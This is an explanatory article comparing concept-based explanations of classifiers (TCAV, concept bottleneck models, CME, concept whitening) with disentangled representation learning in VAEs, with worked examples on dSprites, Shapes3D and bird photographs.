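# Concept-based explanations and disentangled representations: two ways to get human-interpretable concepts from neural networks

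## What are the two traditions looking for?

Concept-based explanation and disentangled representation learning both aim to describe what a neural network has encoded about its input in terms that people understand. Concept-based explanation mostly concerns networks that predict a label, and usually relies on examples that people have annotated with properties such as shape or wing colour. Disentangled representation learning concerns networks that model the data itself, and tries to recover much the same properties with few labels or none. The two developed in separate literatures. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) knew of no earlier systematic comparison and set out to make one in *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*

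An older style of explanation marks the pixels that most affected a prediction. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) uses a photograph of a red sports car to illustrate the problem with this. Highlighting the car's pixels doesn't show whether the classifier responded to the car, its redness or its sportiness. An explanation that names the property does, but only if the name means the same thing to the reader as it does inside the network, and most of the difficulty in both traditions lies in meeting that condition.

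### Representations, and two kinds of model

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and produces another. The network's internal representation of an input is the list that an intermediate layer produces for it. For example, one image in dSprites, a collection of simple computer-drawn shapes, shows a fairly small, tilted white heart in the upper left corner of a black background. The network receives this image as 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixel values. A few layers later, the image may be represented by a list of 50 numbers, and nothing in ordinary training makes any one of them stand for "heart" or "tilted". Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) supplied the vocabulary for this in *Representation Learning*. They wrote that a representation can entangle the explanatory factors behind the data to a greater or lesser degree, and that a good learning algorithm should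 separate them.

A discriminative model learns to predict a label y from an input x, such as the heart image. Its training concerns only the conditional distribution p(y | x), so it can discard whatever the label does not require. A network that classifies shapes, for example, does not need to represent the heart's position. A generative model learns how the inputs themselves arise. It has hidden variables z, a distribution p(z) over them, and a rule p(x | z) for producing an image from them. The heart's position has to be somewhere in z, because the model needs it to draw the heart in the right place.

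Kingma and Welling (2019) explain in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* that generative and discriminative models run in opposite directions. A generative model follows the process that produces an image, in which an object has a three-dimensional form that is projected onto a grid of pixels, while a classifier starts from the pixels and ends with the object. Generative models make stronger assumptions about the data, and those assumptions are nearly always somewhat wrong, so a purely discriminative model will usually make fewer errors when labelled data is plentiful and only the label matters. The case for generative modelling is stronger when labels are scarce and unlabelled examples are plentiful. The main generative model in the disentanglement literature is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses each input into a distribution over a short vector of hidden variables,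 called the latent code, and reconstructs the input from it.

### Concepts and factors of variation

A concept is a property of an input that people recognise and can name, though researchers often use the word more loosely. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) sorts their uses into four types: attributes that people define in advance, such as a beak; clusters of similar samples that a network forms by itself; prototypes, which are training examples or parts of them; and fragments of a textual description of a class. The comparison with disentanglement mainly concerns the first type, because people settle its meaning before anyone looks inside the network. This type also generally requires annotated data.

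A factor of variation is one of the variables that researchers assume generated the data. For natural photographs, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives pose, content, the location of objects and lighting as examples. The heart's factors are known because a program drew it from a shape, a scale, an orientation, a horizontal position and a vertical position, plus a colour that is always white in dSprites. A representation is disentangled when each coordinate of the latent code captures only one of these factors, so that changing one coordinate moves the heart to the right without enlarging or turning it.

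Although concepts describe how people see the data and factors describe the process that produced it, Kazhdan and colleagues argue for treating them as the same thing. They point out that the true generating process is usually unavailable outside a benchmark. If a method needs some examples labelled with their factors, a human annotator has to label them based on perception and knowledge of the domain. The labels therefore record perceived factors of variation, which are concepts. A latent variable that has learned to match such labels is then a concept too, whichever literature it came from.

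This argument seems sound for labels, but it does not apply to latent variables learned without them, since nobody's perception went into those. It also leaves open how closely the factors people perceive match the real ones. Bengio and colleagues mention the hypothesis that people have named categories because the data really do fall into clusters, which brains discovered and culture passed on. If so, concepts and factors should often coincide.

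Marconato and colleagues are the main source for the opposite view. In their model, the generating factors cause an image, which the machine maps to its representation and the person maps to a private vocabulary of concepts. These concepts may be arbitrarily different from the factors. For example, a colour-blind observer cannot tell apart some wavelengths that helped cause the image. An apple looks ripe because of biological processes that most people could not describe, while "redness", which everybody understands, is not one of the causes.

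Human concepts are often coarser than the variables that generate the data. Someone describing the heart would say "upper left", while the drawing program has 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions to choose from. Concepts can also combine simpler ones. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) give the example of "small dark red objects", which combines a high value of redness with a low value of size. In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) first assume that each concept corresponds to exactly one generating variable, up to reordering and a separate transformation of each, then extend the theory to concepts that depend on a group of variables.

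Concepts may also overlap. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that some annotators of bird photographs will call a belly red where others call it rufous, a reddish brown. Concepts may also be causally tied. Anyone who understands the temperature of a piece of metal expects the metal's colour to change with its temperature, so changing one without the other would violate what that person means by the words.

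Sometimes there is no concept to match. This happens even in dSprites, where a square rotated by about a quarter turn looks almost the same as before, although the orientation variable has moved through about ten of its 40 values. A heart has no such symmetry, so the same change is visible.

Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement does not guarantee interpretability, even when factors and coordinates match one to one. For example, a coordinate could depend only on the heart's scale but scramble the order, so that as the coordinate rises the heart goes from small to large to medium. That coordinate would be perfectly disentangled but almost impossible to name by watching the heart change. They therefore also require the map from factor to coordinate to be simple, which in their basic case means that the coordinate on average always rises or always falls as the factor increases.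 They call the two requirements together alignment. They also define a looser version in which variables may mix within a block, as when a network stores a position in polar coordinates.

Rajendran and colleagues respond to this problem by trying to recover only the chosen concepts, not the rest of the generating process. They do not assume that the latent variables are the true mechanism behind the data. They define a simple concept as a direction a in the latent space, and an image has that concept at value b when the inner product ⟨a, z⟩ equals b. More generally, equating concepts with factors seems best treated as an assumption that holds only for some data. Where it fails, a model can be fully disentangled and still return variables that nobody has a word for.

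### One template, several kinds of supervision

With that assumption in place, both traditions fit one template. Let X be the space of inputs, C the space of concept values and Y the space of task labels. A concept predictor g maps X to C, a label predictor f maps C to Y, and the prediction is

ŷ = f(g(x)), or X → C → Y.

Suppose the task is to say whether an image shows a heart, one of the tasks used by Kazhdan and colleagues. For the running example, g should return shape = heart, scale = 0.7 and the other concept values, and f needs only the shape. A concept bottleneck model is a network with this form. For a classifier that is already trained, a function φ first maps the input to the activations at some layer, in a space H, so the prediction becomes f(g(φ(x))), or X → H → C → Y. If a generative model is used instead, its encoder replaces φ, its latent code replaces the activations, and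 a small supervised model, called a probe, predicts the concepts from the code.

These arrows show the order of computation, not causation. Koh and colleagues imagine a model that grades arthritis partly from swelling. The model could work well even if swelling didn't affect the arthritis, because the two are correlated. In a generative model, the arrow from factors to image is supposed to be causal, which is another way the two traditions use similar diagrams to mean different things.

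They differ most visibly in what a training example has to contain.

| Supervision | One training example | For the heart | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full concept annotations | (x, c, y) | The image, the value of every concept, and the label "heart" | Concept bottleneck models |
| Task labels only | (x, y) | The image and the label "heart" | Ordinary classifiers, in which researchers look for concepts afterwards |
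| Pairs of inputs | (x₁, x₂) | Two images of the same heart, one further to the left | Weakly supervised VAEs |
| None | x | The image alone | Unsupervised VAEs |

The methods in the lower rows need more human input than they appear to. An unsupervised model produces coordinates without names, so someone has to feed in annotated images and see which coordinate responds to which annotation. Marconato and colleagues compare this to giving a person a set of knobs, one for each factor, along with a view of the representation. In the second row, some methods for finding concepts in a trained classifier need a small set of concept labels, and the others need a person to inspect and name the concepts they find. Paired images don't supply names either, and someone, or some record, has to establish that the two images in a pair differ in only a few respects. Every row involves human judgement, but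 the rows differ in when it is needed and how much.

### The data

Three datasets recur in this research. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) made dSprites, which they call a unit test of disentanglement. Its factors are shape (3 values: square, ellipse, heart), scale (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) and colour (1). Every combination occurs exactly once, which gives 737,280 images. The *3D Shapes Dataset* of Burgess and Kim (2018), usually called Shapes3D, is a colour counterpart that shows a solid object in a simple room. Its factors are floor hue, wall hue and object hue (10 values each), scale (8), shape (4) and orientation (15). Every combination again occurs exactly once, which gives 480,000 images.

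Images drawn by a program are useful because, unlike ordinary photographs, they come with a record of their true factors. To check whether the fourth latent coordinate encodes orientation, for example, a researcher can compare it with the recorded orientation of every image.

These datasets are convenient but unrealistic. Every combination of factors appears equally often, so the factors are statistically independent, and a heart is as likely to be large as small and as likely to be in one corner as another. Real properties are correlated. dSprites also has no noise, and its handful of factors accounts for everything in the picture. These datasets also limit the comparison between the two traditions. Their concept labels are the generator's own settings rather than annotators' judgments. Because the same labels serve as both concepts and factors, the two coincide by construction, and the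 scores can't show whether people would divide the images into different concepts.

The third dataset, CUB, has labels from human annotators. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) introduced it, with 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk labelled each photograph with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups; belly colour, for example, has 15 options. Wah and colleagues warn that such attribute labels are more error-prone and more subjective than the species labels.

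Koh and colleagues found the attribute labels noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings. They then kept only the attributes present in at least 10 species, which left 112. This is a sensible repair, but the cleaned label describes the species, and it can be wrong for the bird in the photograph if the belly is out of sight or if females and young birds have different plumage. Caltech also cautions that CUB shares images with ImageNet, the large photograph collection used for the initial training of Koh and colleagues' bird network, so some of the test images may have been in the network's training data.

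Researchers can score a model's concepts against CUB's crowd-sourced labels, which the synthetic sets lack. But unlike those sets, CUB does not record the variables that generated each image, so researchers cannot score how well a model has recovered them.

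## How are annotated concepts tied to a classifier?

A label such as "black wings" describes a photograph, so researchers who want to use it to explain a classifier have to connect it to the numbers that the network computes. They can look for the concept inside an already trained classifier, as in testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) and concept-based model extraction (CME). Or they can build a concept bottleneck model, a new classifier that has to predict the concept as a step towards its answer. An explanation of an existing classifier can be false. A bottleneck model avoids much of that risk, but it can't show why another system already in use made a particular decision.

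### TCAV: a direction for each concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV with the question of how far a network's "zebra" score depends on stripes. The network has no output for stripes, and nobody needs to have thought of stripes when training it. The analyst supplies the concept afterwards:

1. Collect photographs of striped things, and a second set of random photographs.
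2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the concept activation vector (CAV), written v, is the vector of length one that is perpendicular to this surface and points to the striped side.
4. For each zebra photograph, compute how fast the zebra score changes as the activations move a tiny distance along v.
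5. Report the fraction of zebra photographs for which the score rises.

Let h = φ(x) be the activations for photograph x, and s(h) the zebra score that the remaining layers compute from them. The quantity in step 4 is a directional derivative, which Kim and colleagues call the conceptual sensitivity:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [s(h + εv) − s(h)] / ε = ∇s(h) · v

The gradient ∇s(h) lists how much the zebra score changes per unit of change in each neuron. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0.

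In a small invented example, a layer has only two neurons. The striped photographs have average activations of (5, 4) and the random ones (1, 1). If the two clouds of points are round and equally large, the best boundary is perpendicular to the line between their centres. That line has direction (4, 3), so v = (0.8, 0.6). The third column below gives the sensitivities of five zebra photographs. The last column repeats the calculation with a slightly different vector, like one that another random set might have produced.

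| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | S with v = (0.8, 0.6) | S with v = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| B | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| C | (−1, 2) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| D | (0.5, 1) | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| E | (−2, 1) | −1.0 | −0.4 |

The first vector gives four positive values out of five, so its TCAV score is 0.8. The second scores 0.6, only because the value for photograph B changed from positive to negative.

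Any set of images, even a meaningless one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, this test removed a spurious result in which dots seemed important for zebras. They also describe relative vectors for comparing related concepts. For example, to compare stripes with dots and mesh patterns, the analyst uses dotted and meshed images as counterexamples instead of random ones.

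Kim and colleagues found that the linear classifier in step 3 could pick out colours at every layer, while its accuracy for objects and people was higher in later layers. High accuracy shows that a layer encodes the concept, but not that the network uses the concept for its prediction. The derivative is supposed to determine whether it does.

To check that TCAV scores reflect how much a network relies on a concept, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written in the picture. The captions were wrong more often in some training sets than in others. The researchers removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. By comparison, fifty people who were shown maps of important pixels identified the more important concept 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.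 This is good evidence for TCAV in a case where the two concepts, picture and caption, are easy to tell apart.

### Where TCAV goes wrong

Flips like the one in photograph B can also occur in larger examples. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found that adding random images makes the scores more stable at first, but often stops helping after a while. They suspect that some images have values so close to zero that their signs keep flipping even when the vector has almost settled. If a concept has no influence at all, each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, however many examples the analyst collects.

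*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no count with a graded one. It divides each sensitivity S by τ, the sensitivity's standard deviation across possible draws of example images, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1 with the cumulative normal distribution Φ. A sensitivity of zero counts as one half. If errors in the sensitivity follow a normal distribution and the analyst has no prior view, Φ(S/τ) is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. With τ = 0.5 for all five zebras, the two vectors in the table score 0.69 and 0.70, instead of 0.8 and 0.6. Schnoor and colleagues also recommend fitting one vector to all the examples, rather than following the usual practice of splitting them into batches and averaging the batches' scores.

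A stable score can still be misleading. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested TCAV on Elements, a set of computer-drawn images in which they controlled which colours, shapes and textures occurred together. For a class of solid red squares, TCAV scored the influence of the concept "cross" as positive at one layer and negative at the next, although linear classifiers could detect shapes at every layer with over 93% accuracy. Layers disagreed completely in only 5.5% of the cases in Elements and 2.1% in a network trained on photographs.

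Correlated concepts are probably the more serious problem. In one version of Elements only triangles could be red, and the vectors for "red" and "triangle" pointed in similar directions. Red then received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which has nothing to do with colour. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it used red. But every red shape in this dataset is a triangle, so a network could use redness as a clue without making mistakes. The TCAV score can't distinguish a network that uses colour from one that merely encodes colour and shape in similar directions. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes a similar case in which vertical lines were red and horizontal lines green. The remedy it reports is to generate counterfactual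 images in which only the concept changes, and to measure the effect on the output.

The example images also affect what the vector means. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the vector will represent stripes on the left. When Nicolson and colleagues used random images as counterexamples for a skin cancer network, their linear classifiers were only 50–65% accurate, so they also tried images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. They recommend fitting vectors at several layers, checking how similar the vectors of related concepts are, and mapping which parts of the image each vector depends on.

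Another assumption is that one straight direction can represent a concept. Chen, Covert and Lee (2022) note in their lecture slides, *Concept-based explanations*, that a complex concept may not fit a single direction, and that sensitivity to tiny changes may not mean much. Gupta and Narayanan list extensions for concepts that no flat boundary can separate. One of them, Concept Gradients, trains a separate concept predictor, which can be nonlinear, and uses its gradient in place of the fixed vector.

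### Concept bottleneck models: building the concepts in

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The network often mistook mild cases for moderate ones, and its score for "mild" rose with a kind of lesion typical of more advanced disease. The doctor they consulted wanted to reduce the weight the model gave this lesion. TCAV can reveal such a problem but provides no way to fix it. Koh and colleagues note more generally that even if some combination of neurons predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to change the activations to alter only that concept.

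Their alternative is to predict the concepts first and then predict the label from them. They take an ordinary network, resize one of its layers to have one neuron per concept, and add a loss that pushes each neuron towards its concept's annotated value. The layers up to and including this one form g, and the later layers form f. For the CUB birds, g is a large image network with 112 outputs, and f is a single linear layer that turns them into scores for 200 species. Their other task is to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using 10 features that radiologists had graded, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing.

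Let L_C measure the error in the concepts, summed over all of them, and L_Y the error in the label. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training, where each sum runs over the training examples:

| Regime | Concept predictor g | Label predictor f |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Minimise Σ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ) | Minimise Σ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ), using the true concepts |
| Sequential | Minimise Σ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ) | Minimise Σ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ), with g held fixed |
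| Joint | Minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ)] over f and g together | Trained together with g |

The regimes differ in what inputs f receives during training. Suppose g often outputs 0.6 for "heart" when the heart is small. An independently trained f has only received 0 or 1, so its response to 0.6 is untested. In sequential training, f can learn that 0.6 usually means a heart. Joint training also adjusts g's outputs to make the label easier to predict, which can make them less accurate as concepts.

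The weight λ on the concept loss limits that freedom. For example, model A might have a label loss of 0.30 and a concept loss of 0.10, while model B has a label loss of 0.20 and a concept loss of 0.50. With λ = 1 the totals are 0.40 and 0.70, so training favours A. With λ = 0.01 they are 0.301 and 0.205, so training favours B, even though its concepts are much worse. The totals are equal at λ = 0.25. The model becomes an ordinary classifier as λ approaches zero and a sequential model as λ grows without limit.

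Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best label accuracy while concept accuracy stayed high, which was 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. These values are not comparable because they multiply different kinds of loss over different numbers of concepts. On the x-rays, λ = 0.01 was too small. The neurons matched their assigned concepts poorly, and replacing their values with the true ones made the predictions slightly worse. Even with the λ that Koh and colleagues recommend, a joint model can encode extra information in its concept values. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that a joint model with a single concept predicted the target far better than a model that received the concept's true value.

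### Correcting a concept by hand

A person who sees a wrong concept value in a bottleneck model can overwrite it and run f again, which Koh and colleagues call a test-time intervention. For the x-rays, the radiologist's value for "bone spur" directly replaces the predicted value, and f computes a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist by taking the values from the dataset. They always corrected the concepts in the same order, starting with the one that had helped most on separate validation data. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error (root mean square) from above 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade.

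In the sequential and joint models for the birds, f receives each concept's logit, an unbounded score that a sigmoid function would turn into a probability. A logit of 1 would not mean "certainly present", so Koh and colleagues correct a concept by setting its logit to the 95th percentile over the training images if the concept is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. Suppose the model gives "black wings" a logit of −0.8 (a probability of 0.31) and the 95th percentile is 3.0 (a probability of 0.95). If the wings are in fact black, the correction raises the logit by 3.8. If f gives black wings a weight of 0.5 for crows, the crow score goes up by 1.9, which may be enough to change the predicted species.

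Koh and colleagues also correct related attributes together, since someone who looks at a wing will report its colour rather than answer a yes-or-no question about each possible colour. They do not correct a concept if the relevant part of the bird is not visible. They call the bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never makes mistakes.

Interventions worked best on independently trained models, as one would expect, because their f learned from true concept values. Without interventions, these models did slightly worse than the others on the x-rays. When Koh and colleagues fed f probabilities instead of logits in a joint bird model, interventions became more effective, but the error without them rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

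*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) compares further options for what to pass to f. Soft values are the probabilities themselves. Hard values are the probabilities rounded to 0 or 1, which blocks extra information but lowers accuracy somewhat. A sampling version draws several sets of zeros and ones according to the probabilities and averages the resulting predictions. Anyone who plans to use interventions has to choose among these options before training, because the model that is most accurate without intervention is not necessarily the one that people can correct most effectively.

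### Concepts with more than two values

Koh and colleagues' bird model treats every concept as a separate yes-or-no question, which is awkward for a concept like shape, where only one value can be correct. Suppose the network's scores for square, ellipse and heart are 1.8, 0.5 and 2.0. Three separate sigmoids turn them into 0.86, 0.62 and 0.88, all above 0.5, so the image is classified as all three shapes.

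For their 2021 comparison with disentanglement methods, Kazhdan and colleagues gave each concept its own output head with one unit per value. A softmax function in each head turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, so raising one lowers the others. The same three scores become 0.40, 0.11 and 0.49, which puts the heart slightly ahead. The full dSprites dataset would need six heads with 1 + 3 + 6 + 40 + 32 + 32 = 114 units in total. Each head has its own classification loss, and f receives the joined outputs of all the heads. They found that this design worked better than the standard one on dSprites and Shapes3D.

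A softmax head ignores the order of its classes. If the true scale is 0.5, the loss is the same whether the model puts its remaining probability on 0.6 or on 1.0. For concepts that are quantities, such as position or the severity of a bone spur, Koh and colleagues' regression version uses the annotation more fully.

### CME: extracting a concept model from a trained classifier

*Now You See Me (CME)* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for getting the two-part structure of a bottleneck model without training a new classifier. The method builds a simpler model that imitates an existing network but uses concepts to make its predictions. It needs concept labels for only some of the training images.

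Suppose a network has learned to classify dSprites figures by both shape and scale, which gives 3 × 6 = 18 classes. The analyst records the activations at every layer and fits a small predictor for each combination of layer and concept, so five layers and six concepts give 30 predictors. For dSprites, Kazhdan and colleagues used a semi-supervised method that spreads known labels to unlabelled images with similar activations. It worked well with 100 labelled images.

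The layer is then chosen separately for each concept:

l(i) = the layer l at which the predictor for concept i has the lowest error

If the shape predictor is wrong for 10% of images at the third layer and 1% at the fourth, CME uses the fourth layer for shape. It may use a different layer for scale. Choosing a layer for each concept helps because simple properties may be clearest early in the network and complex ones later.

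In the last step, the analyst runs all the training images through the chosen concept predictors and trains a label predictor on the predicted concepts. Its targets are the original network's outputs, not the true labels, because the aim is to reproduce the network's behaviour, including its mistakes. Kazhdan and colleagues used logistic regression or a decision tree for this step. From a network trained to recognise shapes, they extracted a tree that branches on the shape concept and that a person can read and check.

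Success is measured by fidelity, the share of inputs for which the extracted model and the original network give the same answer. Fidelity was 100% for the shape task and 99.3% for the shape and scale task. The predictors for shape and scale were accurate when the task needed those concepts, while predictors for irrelevant concepts did poorly, as one would expect if the network had discarded that information.

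Choosing a layer for each concept is reasonable, but the experiments provide little evidence of how much it helps. Kazhdan and colleagues compared CME with Net2Vec, an older method, which they applied only to the last convolutional layer. On the shape task, Net2Vec's fidelity was 24.5%, lower than the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three equally common shapes, so something besides the choice of layer must have gone wrong. On the bird task, the two methods were nearly equal, with 74.4% for CME and 73.8% for Net2Vec.

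The bird results are harder to interpret. CME had concept labels for 15 photographs per species, 3,000 in total, yet its predictions still differed from the network's about a quarter of the time. Kazhdan and colleagues conclude that the network relies on information outside the 112 concepts. They may well be right, but errors in the extracted concepts could also explain the difference. These errors accumulate, since two concepts that are each right for 90% of images may both be right for only 80%. CME got at least four concepts wrong for a quarter of the test photographs. A label predictor given the true concepts identified 96.4% of the birds, so the concepts contain enough information to tell the species apart. Low fidelity therefore shows that the extracted model describes the network poorly, but not whether this is because the network doesn't use the concepts or because CME failed to find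 them.

### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, alter an existing network so that its concept directions are easier to interpret. In ordinary networks the activations often form a long, narrow cloud, in which vectors for unrelated concepts can point the same way. Chen, Bei and Rudin replace one normalisation layer with a module that whitens the activations, which means it centres them, removes the correlations between them and rescales them to equal variance. The module then rotates the axes so that images labelled "aeroplane", for example, have high values on the first axis and images labelled "bed" have high values on the second. These labelled images can come from a separate dataset.

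The average cosine similarity between images of different concepts was about 0.74 in a standard network and 0.05 with the new module, where zero means perpendicular. Adding the module to a trained network required only one more pass through the training data, and accuracy stayed within 1% of the original.

Unlike a bottleneck, the module lets the prediction depend on unnamed axes as well as named ones. A named axis may also fail to detect its concept. When Chen, Bei and Rudin placed the module near the start of the network, the images with the highest values on the "aeroplane" axis generally showed white or grey objects on a blue background, because the early layers could not yet recognise an aeroplane.

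### What the methods need

The methods need different amounts of annotation, and their explanations apply to different things:

| Method | Starting point | Concept labels in the original experiments | What the explanation describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | A trained classifier | As few as 30 images per concept | The classifier, at one layer |
| CME | A trained classifier | 100 images for dSprites, 3,000 for the birds | A simpler model that imitates the classifier |
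| Concept whitening | A trained classifier, then altered | A separate set of images for each concept | The altered classifier |
| Concept bottleneck model | A new classifier | Every training image | The new classifier |

These methods all require someone to choose the concepts beforehand, whereas some others search for them automatically. The effect of omitting a concept depends on the method. TCAV tests each concept separately, so its results cannot show that the list is incomplete. In CME, a missing concept should lower the fidelity. An independent or sequential bottleneck model will predict the label less accurately if the missing concept matters. In a joint model, the omission may go unnoticed because neurons meant for other concepts can carry the missing information.

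TCAV and CME also work only if a small predictor can find the concept in the activations. Koh and colleagues tested this by fitting linear probes to ordinary networks. On the bird images, where they probed only one layer, the average concept error was 9%, compared with 3% for bottleneck models. On the x-rays, the root mean square error was 0.68, compared with 0.53. They conclude that if the concepts are known, it is better to train with them from the start. That is good advice for someone who is free to build a new model. A poor probe result is still useful for explaining an existing one, but it is ambiguous because the network may not have learned the concept, or may encode it in a way that a linear probe misses.

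A bottleneck model does not depend on what an earlier network learned, but the input still has to show the concept. If a bird faces away from the camera, the model can only infer the colour of its belly, most likely by recognising the species first. In that case, it predicts the concept from the species, although the architecture suggests that it predicts the species from the concept.

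## How do generative models separate factors without labels, and why is that not guaranteed?

Unlike TCAV, CME and concept bottleneck models, disentanglement methods can start from images alone. Researchers train a VAE on the images, then check whether its latent coordinates match factors such as scale and position. The coordinates often match to some extent, which is surprising because the training objective does not refer to these factors, and there is a proof that no method can find them in every kind of data.

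### How a VAE learns

A VAE consists of two networks and a fixed distribution. The encoder takes an image x and outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each coordinate j of the latent code. Each pair defines a normal distribution over its coordinate, and together these form the approximate posterior q(z | x), a distribution over codes for that image. The decoder p(x | z) turns a code back into an image. The fixed distribution is the prior p(z), in which each coordinate independently follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1).

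In one training step, the encoder might give the heart image a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on some coordinate. The program draws a random code from the cloud, and the decoder produces an image from it. Training then adjusts both networks to increase

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the reconstruction resembles the original. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the cloud is from the prior and is zero only if they are identical. The name stands for "evidence lower bound", since the whole expression can never exceed log p(x), the log-probability of the image under the model, which is too expensive to compute directly. For bell curves the penalty has a simple formula:

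KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

The penalty for the heart's coordinate is therefore ½ (2.25 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1) = 2.93. With a standard deviation of 0.3 the penalty would be 1.87, so the blurrier code is better unless it lowers the reconstruction term by more than 1.06. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image adds no penalty and carries no information. VAEs typically switch off surplus coordinates in this way.

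β-VAE, a method from Higgins and colleagues, multiplies the penalty by a number β greater than 1. With β = 4, the blurrier code in the example is better unless reconstruction falls by more than 4.2. The latent coordinates often match the factors more closely as a result, but the reconstructions get worse.

### Penalising dependence between coordinates

*Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) explains this trade-off by splitting the penalty, averaged over all images, into two parts. One is the mutual information I(x; z), which measures how much the code reveals about the image. The other is the distance between the prior and q(z), the distribution of codes pooled over all images. Pushing q(z) towards the prior makes the coordinates more independent, which seems desirable if the true factors are independent. Reducing the mutual information removes detail that the decoder needs.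 If β is too large, the code no longer contains enough information to recover the factors.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, divide the penalty further:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The middle term, the total correlation, measures how far the distribution of the pooled codes is from what it would be if each coordinate kept its own distribution but varied independently of the others. It is zero if the coordinates are independent, and −½ log(1 − 0.8²) = 0.51 for two normally distributed coordinates with a correlation of 0.8. The last term only keeps each coordinate's own distribution close to the prior.

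FactorVAE, the method of Kim and Mnih, keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts the total correlation multiplied by a weight γ. Computing this quantity exactly would require a pass through the whole dataset at every step, so they estimate it with an extra classifier:

1. Take the codes of a batch of images.
2. Make a second batch by shuffling each coordinate separately, so that one code might combine the position of one image with the scale of another. This destroys any dependence between coordinates.
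3. Train the classifier to output the probability D that a code is genuine rather than shuffled.
4. Estimate the total correlation as the average of log(D / (1 − D)) over the genuine codes.

If the classifier can only guess, D is 0.5 and the estimate is zero. If it gives every genuine code a probability of 0.8, the estimate is log 4 = 1.39.

β-TCVAE, from Chen and colleagues, estimates the total correlation from each batch with a weighted formula, and so needs no classifier. It multiplies only the middle term by β, which makes its objective equivalent to FactorVAE's with γ = β − 1. On dSprites and a set of computer-drawn faces, Chen and colleagues got better disentanglement than with β-VAE at high values of β, and a better model of the data. Removing the mutual information term altogether made no significant difference, so the total correlation does appear to be the useful part to penalise.

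However, a low total correlation is not enough. Kim and Mnih point out that it is zero when the distribution of codes for every image equals the prior, in which case the code contains no information about the image. A more basic problem remains even when the code contains all the information about the image and its coordinates are independent.

### The impossibility theorem

Suppose the images vary in only two ways, the heart's horizontal position z₁ and its scale z₂. The two factors are independent and, in suitable units, each follows a standard normal distribution. Now define two new coordinates by rotating the axes by 45 degrees:

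u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁) / √2

The new coordinates each have mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is half the variance of z₂ minus half the variance of z₁, which is zero. They are also jointly normal, so they are independent standard normal variables, like the original factors.

Any decoder that works with z also works with u if it first rotates u back to z. The two decoders produce the same images with the same probabilities. But increasing u₁ by 1 moves the heart right by 0.71 units and enlarges it by 0.71 units. Someone who has only the images cannot tell whether z or u is the true code. The total correlation does not help, because it is zero for both.

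Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem extends beyond normal distributions. If there are at least two latent variables, and they are continuous and independent, so that p(z) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ), then there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but almost everywhere each coordinate of f(z) changes with every coordinate of z.

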